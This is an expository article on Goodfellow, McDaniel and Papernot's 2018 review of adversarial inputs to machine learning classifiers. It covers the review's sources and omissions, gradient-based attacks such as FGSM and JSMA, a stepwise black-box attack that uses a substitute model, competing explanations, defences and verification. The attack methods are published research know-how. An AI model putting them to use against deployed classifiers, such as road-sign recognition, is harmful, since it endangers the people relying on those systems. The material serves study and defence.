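# "Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs" by Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018)

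## Where the article came from and whom it reached

*Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (2018) is a review article on how slightly altered inputs make machine learning models fail, and on the defences against them. Ian Goodfellow, Patrick McDaniel and Nicolas Papernot wrote it for *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing. The article appeared on pages 56 to 66 of the July 2018 issue, under the heading "contributed articles". Goodfellow was then a staff research scientist at Google Brain. McDaniel held a chair at Pennsylvania State University, where Papernot was working on a doctorate with a Google fellowship in security. The US Army's research office and laboratory helped fund the work. The magazine advertised an accompanying short video as a discussion by the authors, though its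 caption names only Papernot.

A box near the start lists three "key insights". First, machine learning developers have traditionally assumed a benign environment, in which nobody tampers with the data. Second, there are many attacks on finished models but few strong countermeasures. Third, the authors propose more tools for verification to end the arms race between attackers and defenders. Verification means giving a proof or other compelling argument that a system will not misbehave anywhere in a stated range of inputs, which the usual practice of testing cannot do.

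### The assumption that attackers break

The article deals mainly with classifiers, functions that assign an input, such as a photograph of a road sign, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "stop" or "yield". A classifier's designers choose its architecture, which is the general form of the function. Training then sets the parameters, the numbers in that form that determine what the function computes.

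Training requires a large collection of examples with their correct classes, and a loss, which is a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. If a model with parameters θ predicts f(x; θ) for an input x whose correct class is y, training adjusts θ to make the average of the loss L(f(x; θ), y) over all the examples as small as it can. It usually does this with the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. Training takes many small steps against the gradient, each of which lowers the loss a little. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the input, and shift the input to raise the loss.

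Developers judge a trained model by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers it gives on inputs kept out of training. Test accuracy predicts later performance only if every example, in training and afterwards, is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Goodfellow (2018) noted in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the summary of a keynote lecture at a security workshop, that most work in the field had relied on this assumption, abbreviated "I.I.D." for "independent and identically distributed". If it holds, a model that misreads two in a hundred test photographs should misread about two in a hundred of the photographs it processes in use.

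The condition that training and test inputs come from the same distribution often fails without anyone intending it. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot give the example of a model trained on pictures from one camera and then used with another. An attacker breaks the condition on purpose, by looking for the inputs on which the model does worst and sending those, so that a mistake too rare to affect average performance much can occur every time. An input that an attacker has designed to make a model give a wrong output is called an adversarial example, and the change the attacker adds to a legitimate input is called the perturbation. The article mentions but does not cover poisoning, in which attackers corrupt the training data.

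### Earlier research and the dispute over priority

In their survey *Wild Patterns*, which the journal *Pattern Recognition* accepted in the month the CACM article appeared, Biggio and Roli date the field's beginning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed how to fool a linear spam filter. Such a filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The spammer misspells words that count heavily against a message, or adds words typical of legitimate mail, starting with the largest weights so that a few changes are enough and the message stays readable. Lowd and Meek extended the work in 2005. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues asked more generally whether machine learning could be secure, and sorted the possible attacks into those on training and those on the finished model.

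Nonlinear classifiers, whose output is not a simple weighted sum, proved vulnerable to attack, though researchers had hoped for a while that they would hold up better. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive attack got 0.025% of the malicious files past a nonlinear version, and they suspected that the nonlinearity explained the low rate. An attacker can use the gradient of even a complicated function to find which input features to change, and Biggio and colleagues showed the same year that this was enough to defeat nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used this method on nonlinear PDF detectors and found them vulnerable too.

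Szegedy and colleagues, including Goodfellow, came to adversarial examples from another direction in a paper posted online in 2013 and presented at a conference in 2014. They wanted to understand what deep neural networks (networks with many layers) had learned about images, so they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see the object or its background change, but the changes turned out to be almost invisible. The paper drew wide attention, and Biggio and Roli complain that a growing number of authors have since dated the whole field to 2014 and rediscovered what security researchers already knew. Papernot and McDaniel co-wrote several of the papers that Biggio and Roli list as examples.

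Biggio has a stake in this dispute, since his own work is the most likely to be neglected, but Goodfellow's slides support him. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, a talk at a machine learning conference in December 2017, Goodfellow (2017) showed a timeline that starts with Dalvi in 2004 and lists Biggio in 2013, with the note "fool neural nets", before Szegedy. Szegedy's entry is "fool ImageNet classifiers imperceptibly" (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs), which is a narrower and more defensible claim to novelty.

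The CACM article has no such timeline. Its 35 references include Barreno's paper of 2006, which it cites for the classification of attackers, but neither Dalvi's nor Biggio's. Fourteen of the 35 have at least one of the three authors on them. The gap affects who gets credit for particular ideas:

- Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first demonstration of transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another. Biggio and Roli claim the first such experiment for the 2013 paper by Biggio's group, at least for the case where the attacker trains the same kind of model on different data.
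- The article also traces adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples that carry their correct labels, to Szegedy and colleagues. Biggio and Roli find much the same idea in Dalvi's paper, where the defender repeatedly retrains the filter on simulated attacks.

The article omits the older work, although Goodfellow clearly knew of it by the end of 2017. The authors may have finished the text before the talk, or they may have thought spam filters would distract general readers. Someone who first met the subject here, and read that the study of adversarial examples was "in its infancy", could hardly have guessed that attacks of this kind had been in the research literature for fourteen years.

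### The blog posts behind the text

Much of the article had already appeared online. In December 2016, Papernot and Goodfellow started a blog with the post *Breaking things is easy*. The blog accompanied CleverHans, their free software library for measuring how vulnerable a model is to adversarial examples. They meant the blog for news of the field and for ideas "not yet concrete enough for traditional academic publishing". Like the later CACM article, the post begins with the observation that machine learning can now outperform people on naturally occurring inputs but fails dramatically when someone interferes with them.

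Two further posts supplied whole passages of the article. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, posted by Goodfellow and Papernot in February 2017, contains the article's accounts of adversarial training and of defensive distillation, a technique in which one model learns from the output probabilities of another. The two versions are almost word for word the same, apart from small changes such as road signs in place of dogs and cats. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, which they posted in June 2017, provided most of the article's material on verification, including the definitions of testing and verification and the argument that testing can only show that at least a certain number of inputs cause failure, when security needs an assurance that at most a certain number do. The discussion of whether theory favours the attacker or the defender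 and the closing case for CleverHans as a common standard also come from the June post. The article's long explanation of how to construct attacks, with its formulas, has no counterpart in the three posts.

Authors may properly reuse their own informal writing, though the reference list omits the posts and McDaniel's name is on none of them. The date matters more to a reader, because the passages on defences and verification describe the field as it stood in the first half of 2017, a year or more before the cover date. None of the article's dated references is later than 2017. That is a long gap in a subject where new defences appeared and were broken within months. In December 2016, Papernot and Goodfellow hoped to see more effective defences within a year. The "key insights" of July 2018 still describe strong countermeasures as few, but much of the text beneath them was written too early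 to show whether defences had improved as they hoped.

### Readers and uses

The article may have introduced computer scientists at large to the security of machine learning. It appeared in CACM, which goes to ACM members whatever their specialty, and it assumes no knowledge of the field. It explains what a classifier is and uses a single example, a stop sign that a car misclassifies as a yield sign, through most of the argument.

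*Communications of the ACM* had already covered the subject in 2016, when its news section ran *Learning Securely*. That article quotes Goodfellow and Papernot at length and reports, among other results, their attack with McDaniel on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. In some respects it is the better introduction. It notes that researchers had studied such attacks in spam filtering and malware detection for more than a decade, a history the 2018 article omits. It also includes a result that challenges Goodfellow's explanation for adversarial examples, which was that neural networks behave too much like linear functions. Three researchers at Berkeley had found that boosted trees, a highly nonlinear kind of model, were also very easy to fool.

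Readers could also learn about the subject elsewhere. In February 2017 *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a post on a blog that summarises computer science papers, explained several of the main results, and anyone could read the CleverHans posts for free. The article can therefore at most have widened an existing awareness of the subject. The magazine covered the topic again later in a news article, "Deceiving AI".

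It is hard to establish how many people read the article. Its entry in dblp, a bibliography of computer science, and Penn State's record of it give the pages and the date but no count of downloads or citations. A circulation figure would not be enough either, because it measures how many copies went out, not how many members read the article. The magazine's present reach is also little help. Communications of the ACM has since become free to read, with the stated aim of attracting people outside the society, so the article may be easier to get now than it was in 2018.

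Citation counts across the field suggest that research papers are the main channel among specialists. *Influential Security Papers*, which ranks papers from security conferences between 1980 and 2025, puts a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner on stronger attacks against neural networks first, with 11,403 citations on Google Scholar in June 2025. The ranking covers only conference papers, so the absence of a magazine article is not evidence about its influence. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Adversarial machine learning* measures research output instead, and counts 8,984 English-language articles with an author in China from 2019 to 2024 and 6,064 with one in the United States. Over that period, output grew by 105% in China and shrank by 9% in the United States. This pattern would be odd if an American magazine article had set off the growth, but so many other things drive research budgets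 that the figures can neither confirm nor rule out an influence.

The one clear sign of official use is a citation in a draft report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in October 2019. The draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), was meant to give the field a common vocabulary. It names five primary sources and eight "additional" ones, including "Goodfellow (2018) [8]", which the reference list confirms is the CACM article. The primary sources include Biggio and Roli's survey and a longer, more technical review that Papernot and McDaniel wrote with two colleagues, known as the "SoK" (for "systematization of knowledge").

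The draft makes little visible use of the article. Only one of its 104 glossary entries cites the article, the one for "generative model" (a model that produces new data), and that citation looks like a mistake, because the article does not discuss generative models. The word "generative" appears in it only once, in a note on Goodfellow's career that calls him the inventor of generative adversarial networks, so the compilers may have meant to cite another of his works. The draft's account of attacks on finished models does closely resemble the article's. Tabassi and colleagues present the same three algorithms in the same order, and similarly remark that methods that don't use gradients typically need to see the model's confidence in its answers. They may have taken this from the article or from one of the other surveys, which by their own account overlap considerably. NIST withdrew the draft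 in March 2023, when it published a successor.

Some specialist courses make the same choice as NIST and assign the SoK or Biggio and Roli's survey instead of the CACM article. This is unsurprising, since students who intend to work in the field need the fuller treatment and the older history. These choices are little evidence of whether the article reached the programmers, managers and researchers in other branches of computing for whom the magazine published it, because people who read an article to learn what a subject is about seldom cite it.

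## How the article explains attacks

The running example in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* is an attack on a self-driving car. A camera photographs a stop sign, a classifier identifies the sign, and the car acts on the result. The attacker wants the classifier to mistake the stop sign for a yield sign, so that the car may fail to stop. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot show two photographs of a stop sign that look the same to a person. They added a small, precisely computed perturbation to one, which a neural network classifies as a yield sign.

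An attacker who alters a stop sign to fool a classifier must leave it a stop sign. If the attacker puts up a real yield sign or paints a yield symbol over the old one, the classifier is right to answer "yield". For photographs, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot therefore require that a person can still recognise the object. The requirement is different for other uses. Altered malware, for example, must still run and do its damage.

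### What attackers know and want

The authors sort attackers by what they know about the model and what they want from it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameter values and can run a copy of it privately. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the model's internals and can at most query it by sending inputs and reading its answers. In a diagram, the authors divide attackers' knowledge more finely. An attacker may know both the architecture and the training data, only one of them, or neither. Attackers who know neither may have an "oracle" that answers their queries, or only some samples.

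An attacker's least ambitious goal is to make the model less confident. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, and a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as "yield". Attacks become harder as the attacker knows less and wants a more specific result. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot call this a preliminary measure of an attacker's strength because it ignores computing power, which cryptographers usually consider. They also distinguish attackers who can send a file directly to the model from those who must work through the camera.

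### Searching for a perturbation

A white-box attack is an optimisation problem. Given a photograph x and a target class t, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation δ that puts the photograph in the target class:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t

In an untargeted attack, t can be any class except the correct one. The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the perturbation's size. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed components, here the pixels, so an attacker who keeps it small alters few pixels, perhaps drastically. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one component, so keeping it small means that every pixel may change, but only slightly. The attacker can also fix the maximum size and look for the perturbation within that limit that raises the loss most.

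Neither version can be solved exactly in practice for most interesting models, but a perturbation can work without being the smallest possible. The article describes three gradient-based ways to find one that is good enough.

L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimisation method that improves a candidate solution over many steps. Szegedy and colleagues used it to find the first imperceptible perturbations of photographs. Carlini and Wagner later found smaller ones with a different optimiser and objectives designed for the task. Both approaches need a lot of computation. An attacker can stop the search early to save time, but then fails more often.

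The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it by treating the loss as a linear function of the input in the neighbourhood of x. The best perturbation then has a simple formula:

x* = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The sign is +1 where the gradient is positive and −1 where it is negative, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In one of their examples, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, changed a network's classification of a photograph.

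The CACM article wrongly describes FGSM as keeping the ℓ0 norm of the perturbation constant. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the formula for a limit on the "max norm", another name for ℓ∞. The mistake could mislead a newcomer, who would expect an attack with a fixed ℓ0 norm to change only a few pixels, when FGSM normally changes nearly all of them. It is probably a typing error, since the article explains both norms correctly earlier on the same page.

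The Jacobian saliency map approach (JSMA) selects pixels to change using the Jacobian, a table of how fast each of the model's outputs changes with each input component. The attacker uses this table to score every pixel by how much changing it would raise the output for "yield" and lower the outputs for the other classes. The attacker then alters the highest-scoring pixels, one after another, until the model classifies the image as "yield". Larger changes to each pixel usually mean that fewer pixels have to change.

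FGSM suits an attacker who needs many adversarial examples quickly, but its perturbations are relatively large and may be easier to detect. L-BFGS and JSMA take more computation but produce less noticeable perturbations. FGSM can do better than L-BFGS when the gradient is very small, because it uses only the gradient's sign. According to the article, all three fool undefended models nearly every time on standard benchmarks, and L-BFGS almost always fools defended models too, given enough time.

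### How small changes add up

The reason a single crude step is enough is easiest to see in a linear model. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. It outputs "stop" if the total is positive and "yield" if it is negative. For a certain photograph, the total is 0.6.

The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but together the thousand changes lower it by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4, and the answer changes to "yield". If the classifier had only 10 inputs, the same attack would lower the score only to 0.59, and the answer would stay the same.

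In general, the score shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. The ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε regardless of the number of inputs, but its effect on the score grows with that number. Even a small photograph has thousands of inputs. The size of the shift also depends on the direction of each change. If the thousand inputs moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.03.

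Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model made errors on 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the images perturbed with an ε of 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. This perturbation is much larger than the one in the photograph, but people can still read the digits.

### Attacking a model from outside

A car maker is unlikely to publish its classifier's parameters, and without them an attacker cannot compute the gradient. The attacker can instead train a substitute, which is another model for the same task, and attack that. Some of the adversarial examples that fool the substitute will also fool the target, a property called transferability.

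An attacker with no access to the target can collect and label a training set by hand, which is slow and expensive. It is cheaper to let the target do the labelling:

1. The attacker collects a few photographs of each kind of sign and asks the target to classify them.
2. The attacker trains a substitute on the photographs and the target's answers.
3. For each photograph, the attacker uses the substitute's Jacobian to make a new image, shifted in a direction to which the substitute's output is sensitive.
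4. The attacker asks the target to classify the new images, adds them to the collection, and trains the substitute again. Several rounds of this make the substitute's boundaries between classes resemble the target's.
5. The attacker runs FGSM or JSMA on the substitute and sends the results to the target.

Some black-box attacks need no substitute. A genetic algorithm, for example, makes many random variants of an input and keeps those that bring the target closest to a mistake. The attacker must know or estimate the target's confidence in its answers, and the large number of queries makes the owner more likely to notice the attack.

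The same three authors had used substitutes in the attack on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google that the magazine's news section reported in 2016. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, uploaded MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to both companies' machine learning services, and each service trained a classifier by its own method. To train the substitutes, they started with 100 digits and doubled the collection three times, which took 800 queries to each classifier. They then used FGSM with an ε of 0.3 to alter 10,000 test digits. The table shows the share of altered digits that the hosted classifiers got wrong, including results from a longer version of the attack.

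| Substitute | Queries | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| Deep neural network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| Deep neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |

Logistic regression, the better substitute at 800 queries, is a simple model that turns weighted sums of the inputs into probabilities. The experiment shows that an outsider can fool a model without knowing what kind it is, but the conditions were favourable. An ε of 0.3 is nearly a third of the range from black to white. The targets were the researchers' own digit classifiers, not products in use, and they got about 8% of unaltered digits wrong. Papernot and colleagues also found from Amazon's documentation that its service used logistic regression, like their more successful substitute. In a separate test, more than 94% of the adversarial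 examples for one logistic regression model had fooled another.

Transfer between different kinds of model varies much more. Papernot and colleagues made adversarial examples for five kinds of digit classifier and tested them on all five, producing the "transferability matrix" that the CACM article reprints. Of the examples made for logistic regression, 91.43% fooled a support vector machine, which places its boundaries as far as possible from the training examples, and 87.42% fooled a decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions. The deep neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on which model the examples were made for. A majority vote of all five models gave little protection, since 44.14% of the examples made for logistic regression fooled it.

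According to the caption in CACM, all the examples had perturbations of similar size, but those made for the decision tree were much smaller. Papernot and colleagues explain that they could not adjust the tree attack to match the others. Its perturbations averaged 1.05% on their measure, compared with 11.5% for the deep network, logistic regression and the support vector machine. Where examples made for the tree failed to fool another model, the perturbations may have been too small.

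In the matrix, any wrong answer also counts as a success, but the attacker in the running example needs the answer "yield". This difference may not matter much for handwritten digits, where Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a neural network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a 2017 study of larger models and datasets by Liu and colleagues, who found that untargeted examples transfer easily but that targeted ones rarely make a second model give the intended class. An outsider could therefore more easily make a road-sign classifier give some wrong answer than make it answer "yield".

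### Why adversarial examples exist

The CACM article attributes adversarial examples to "unreasonably linear extrapolation", an explanation Goodfellow and colleagues gave in 2014. Designers build neural networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. If changing an image in a certain direction raises the score for "yield", the score may therefore keep rising far beyond anything in the training photographs. The arithmetic of the linear example applies roughly to the whole network.

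Linearity would explain why FGSM works and why its results transfer between models, since models that learn the same task tend to learn similar weights. It also fits the behaviour of radial basis function (RBF) networks, which respond strongly only near particular points. One RBF network misclassified 55.4% of digits altered with FGSM, but its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a more linear network. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linearity did not account for every mistake that transferred.

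This explanation does not easily account for the boosted trees in the magazine's 2016 news article. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many decision trees, so their score changes in jumps rather than smoothly. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) looked for the smallest perturbations that would make various models confuse handwritten 2s and 6s. Boosted trees and another tree-based model were the easiest to fool under all four norms they tried. The comparison with neural networks is not quite fair, because they could compute the exact minimum for trees but could only search for a small perturbation for neural networks. But they also had exact results for linear models, and the trees were easier to fool than those.

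The CACM article's remark that highly nonlinear models are more robust is therefore wrong as a general rule, but linearity could still be the main reason neural networks are vulnerable. The model that Kantchelian and colleagues found hardest to fool was a support vector machine with radial basis functions, which has the kind of nonlinearity that should make a model robust under Goodfellow's theory. However, they did not have an exact figure for the smallest change that would fool this model either.

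*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear explanation more directly. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and bend only at the borders between them. The paper found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the network bends more often in the FGSM direction than in a random direction. This refutes the strict version of the explanation, which requires both images to lie in the same region. A looser version could still hold, because a function can bend many times and still rise steadily overall. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, add that attacks which recompute the gradient after every small step work better than FGSM, although the extra steps would gain nothing if the network were truly linear.

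Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the cause lies in the data instead. Images contain patterns that help to predict the class, they argue, but that people do not notice and small perturbations can change. In one experiment they altered images until a network put them in a chosen wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. An image that looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". The new network still did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes. Networks that learn the same patterns would share the same weaknesses, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

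This seems to be true of only some adversarial examples. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the experiment and then trained four more copies of an attacked network from different random starting points. With very small perturbations, many adversarial examples barely affected the copies, and the researchers call these "bugs" of one network. With larger perturbations, most examples affected the copies too, as expected if they exploit patterns in the data. When the researchers deliberately made examples that did not transfer, random cropping, flipping, rotation and colour changes returned about 86% of them to the correct class, but ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong class about 95% of the time.

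Two papers from 2025 attribute adversarial examples to how networks store information. A network often represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features have to overlap, which is called superposition. A change to one feature then disturbs others, and an attacker can combine many of these side effects. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small linear networks to name the class with the largest total among their inputs. Attacks succeeded when the network had fewer internal dimensions than classes, but 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples when it had as many dimensions as classes. Only 5% of attacks transferred between networks that had learned different arrangements of features, but 98% did when the training data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

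These networks were linear with or without superposition, so linearity was not enough to make them vulnerable. But the correct answer in this artificial task comes from adding up inputs, which is hardly true of recognizing road signs. Stevinson and colleagues present their account as a refinement of the linear explanation, and superposition as one sufficient cause among several. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. In toy models, they found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they showed only that adversarial training changes superposition, which leaves open whether superposition made the network vulnerable.

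Salvatore and colleagues attribute the success of attacks to the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned the result to a chosen class, such as cat, with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary network and small images of 3,072 values each, the results varied in about 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs of one class vary in about 10 to 20. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to every image, so a small change to any photograph can move it into that region. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy (the share of test inputs still classified correctly under attack within a stated perturbation limit) had regions with fewer dimensions.

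That correlation does not establish a cause, and the measurement is partly circular. If a slight change is enough to turn noise into a confident "cat", the resulting images are still mostly noise, so they naturally vary in almost every direction. Salvatore and colleagues themselves write that researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. The CACM article's one-sentence explanation gives no sign of this disagreement.

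## How the article explains defences, testing and verification

Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot divide defences into three classes: changes to how a model learns, checks on its inputs, and changes to its architecture. They judge all three inadequate and therefore argue that developers should prove their models safe instead of only testing them. The article gives most space to the two training methods, which come from the February 2017 blog post. The post has no equivalent of the short passages on inputs and architecture.

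### Three classes of defence

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training. At each step, the training program perturbs photographs of stop signs to make the current model misclassify them as yield signs. It then adjusts the parameters so that the model classifies the altered photographs as stop signs too. The program needs new perturbations at each step because changing the parameters creates new weaknesses. L-BFGS was too slow to run at every step, so adversarial training became practical only with FGSM.

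Defensive distillation uses two models. The developer trains the first with "hard" labels, which give a photograph of a stop sign a 100% probability of being "stop". The trained model might instead give a probability of 95%. The developer then trains a second model to reproduce the first model's probabilities, called "soft" labels. Other researchers had invented distillation to make a small model imitate a large one. Here the two can be the same size, because the aim is a smoother model, whose output changes less abruptly as the input changes. The second model resists FGSM and JSMA better than the first.

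Input validation means rejecting or cleaning up suspicious inputs before the model receives them. Cameras and light obey physical laws, so a real photograph never contains certain patterns, such as neighbouring pixels with exceptionally high contrast. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot warn that such checks suit only one kind of input, depend on the surroundings, and may make attacks harder without preventing them. They cite no experiments. A contrast check might detect JSMA, which can change a few pixels drastically, but would be unlikely to detect FGSM, which, with an ε of 0.007, changes the difference between two neighbouring pixels by at most 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1.

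Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot discuss architecture in only three sentences. They recommend highly nonlinear models as more robust, but concede that such models are harder to train and usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. They hope someone will find an architecture that is both robust and easy to train. Boosted trees are a counterexample to the claim that highly nonlinear models are more robust.

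### Gradient masking

Adversarial training and defensive distillation generally work against white-box attacks that need little computation. Slow iterative attacks still break them, and so do adversarial examples made on a substitute model. The article attributes these failures to gradient masking, in which the defence hides the gradient that attackers follow but doesn't remove the model's mistakes.

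Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot had coined the term "gradient masking" with colleagues in 2016, and Goodfellow and Papernot explained it in February 2017 with a thought experiment. Suppose a model rates a picture as 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. A tiny change to the picture changes these numbers slightly, and the attacker can use the gradient to find which changes raise the figure for "cat". Now suppose the owner makes the model output only the most likely class. After a tiny change the output is still "airplane", so the gradient is zero and the attacker learns nothing from it. But the model still classifies every picture as it did before, including the ones it gets wrong. The attacker can train a substitute model that does output probabilities, use its gradient to alter pictures, and send them to the original model, which will often misclassify them.

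Adversarial training and distillation both hide the gradient unintentionally. The evidence comes from comparing two attacks. Adversarial examples made for another model often fooled a defended model even when a direct attack on it failed. If the training had corrected the model's mistakes, those examples should have failed too. The article explains that an attacker can also get around the defence by taking a random step away from the original photograph before computing the gradient. This step can lead out of the small region where the defence hides the gradient.

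For adversarial training, this verdict is broader than the evidence. In the February post, Goodfellow and Papernot explained that developers usually trained against single-step attacks such as FGSM, and that iterative attacks then usually succeeded. The article drops that explanation and classes adversarial training as a whole as gradient masking. Yet in June 2017 Madry and colleagues had posted *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which trains against attacks of many steps. It treats training as a problem with two levels:

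minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner part searches for the worst perturbation within a fixed limit, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to withstand it. Madry and colleagues aimed at security against any "first-order adversary", meaning any attacker who relies on gradients. Their paper had been online for a year by the magazine's cover date, but it is not among the article's 35 references. The article therefore left out the version of adversarial training to which its criticism applied least. The references include a paper on adversarial training from May 2017, so Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot may have finished this passage just before Madry's paper appeared.

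### What testing can establish

Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot link the weakness of these defences to how developers evaluate them. Suppose a developer perturbs 10,000 test photographs with FGSM and the model misclassifies 30 of them. At least 30 photographs then have adversarial versions, but a slower attack might succeed on 900, and a better one on all 10,000. Testing therefore gives only a lower bound on the number of failures, and the developer needs an upper bound to show that the model is secure. If the slower attack did succeed on 900, and the developer could prove that 8,500 photographs have no adversarial version within the permitted limit, the true number of failures would be between 900 and 1,500.

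An image has too many possible perturbations to try them all. If it has 1,000 input values and each can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are 3^1000 versions of the image, or about 10^477.

The argument holds because attackers choose their inputs. If inputs were drawn at random from the same distribution as the test photographs, testing would give a statistical upper bound on the error rate. A model that makes no mistakes on 3,000 random photographs has, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 0.1%. Goodfellow and Papernot acknowledged in their June 2017 post, but not in the article, that statistical learning theory offers guarantees for natural inputs, though these are often too conservative for engineers to use.

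Even the lower bound depends on the quality of the attack used in the test. If a model with a new defence withstands the researchers' own version of an attack, the defence may be strong, or they may have programmed the attack badly. The CleverHans library was meant to remove this doubt by giving everyone the same carefully written attacks and defences. Researchers who used the same version of the library in similar computing environments could also compare their results.

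In a June 2017 post, Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that high accuracy against a CleverHans attack "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". This contradicted their argument earlier in the post that testing cannot find every failure. A model with a masked gradient could pass the library's FGSM test and still fail against adversarial examples made with a substitute model. In the 2018 article, they and McDaniel correctly claim only that a defence with high accuracy overcomes "this standard implementation of the attack", and they add that standardised testing cannot replace verification.

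### Verifying a neighbourhood

The verification systems described in the article check one input at a time. The user picks a photograph x and a neighbourhood around it, such as all the images in which no pixel differs from the corresponding pixel in x by more than ε. The system then tries to prove that the model assigns every image in the neighbourhood to the same class.

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues present one such system in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016). It searches the neighbourhood systematically, layer by layer through the network, using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a given set of logical and arithmetic conditions. With few dimensions, it sometimes found adversarial examples within seconds. But the work grows exponentially with the number of features, which makes the search impractical for larger images. For large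 networks, the system has to make assumptions, for example that only some of the network's units matter for a given image. It would miss an adversarial example that works through the other units, so its result is not an absolute guarantee.

*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, handles larger networks by specialising in those built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on either side of zero. Once every unit's side is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can check. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of sides. According to the summary in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), Reluplex avoids checking most of these by temporarily allowing a unit's input and output to violate the ReLU rule, repairing violations as it goes, and considering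 a unit's two sides separately only when necessary. Katz and colleagues tested it on networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu, and could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier techniques could analyse.

A proof of this kind has two limits, even with a fast solver. First, an attacker may use an input outside the neighbourhood. Shifting a picture of a stop sign slightly to the left may turn pixels at its edge from red to white. That is a large change in the ℓ∞ norm, but the picture still shows a stop sign. Second, the proof covers only the photographs that the developer chose. A car will photograph signs that nobody has verified, and Goodfellow and Papernot noted in the June post that no one can list all future natural inputs. As a fallback, they suggested partial verification modelled on fuzzing, in which security researchers test a program with many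 unusual inputs.

The article also wrongly calls Huang's system the first to verify that a network's output class stays constant across a neighbourhood. The June post credits Pulina and Tacchella, who published their system in 2010. It could handle only one hidden layer, and they demonstrated it on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. The article's sentence about Huang is almost the same as the post's sentence about Pulina, so the mistake probably arose when the passage was shortened. Pulina and Tacchella are also missing from the reference list.

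### Does theory favour the attacker?

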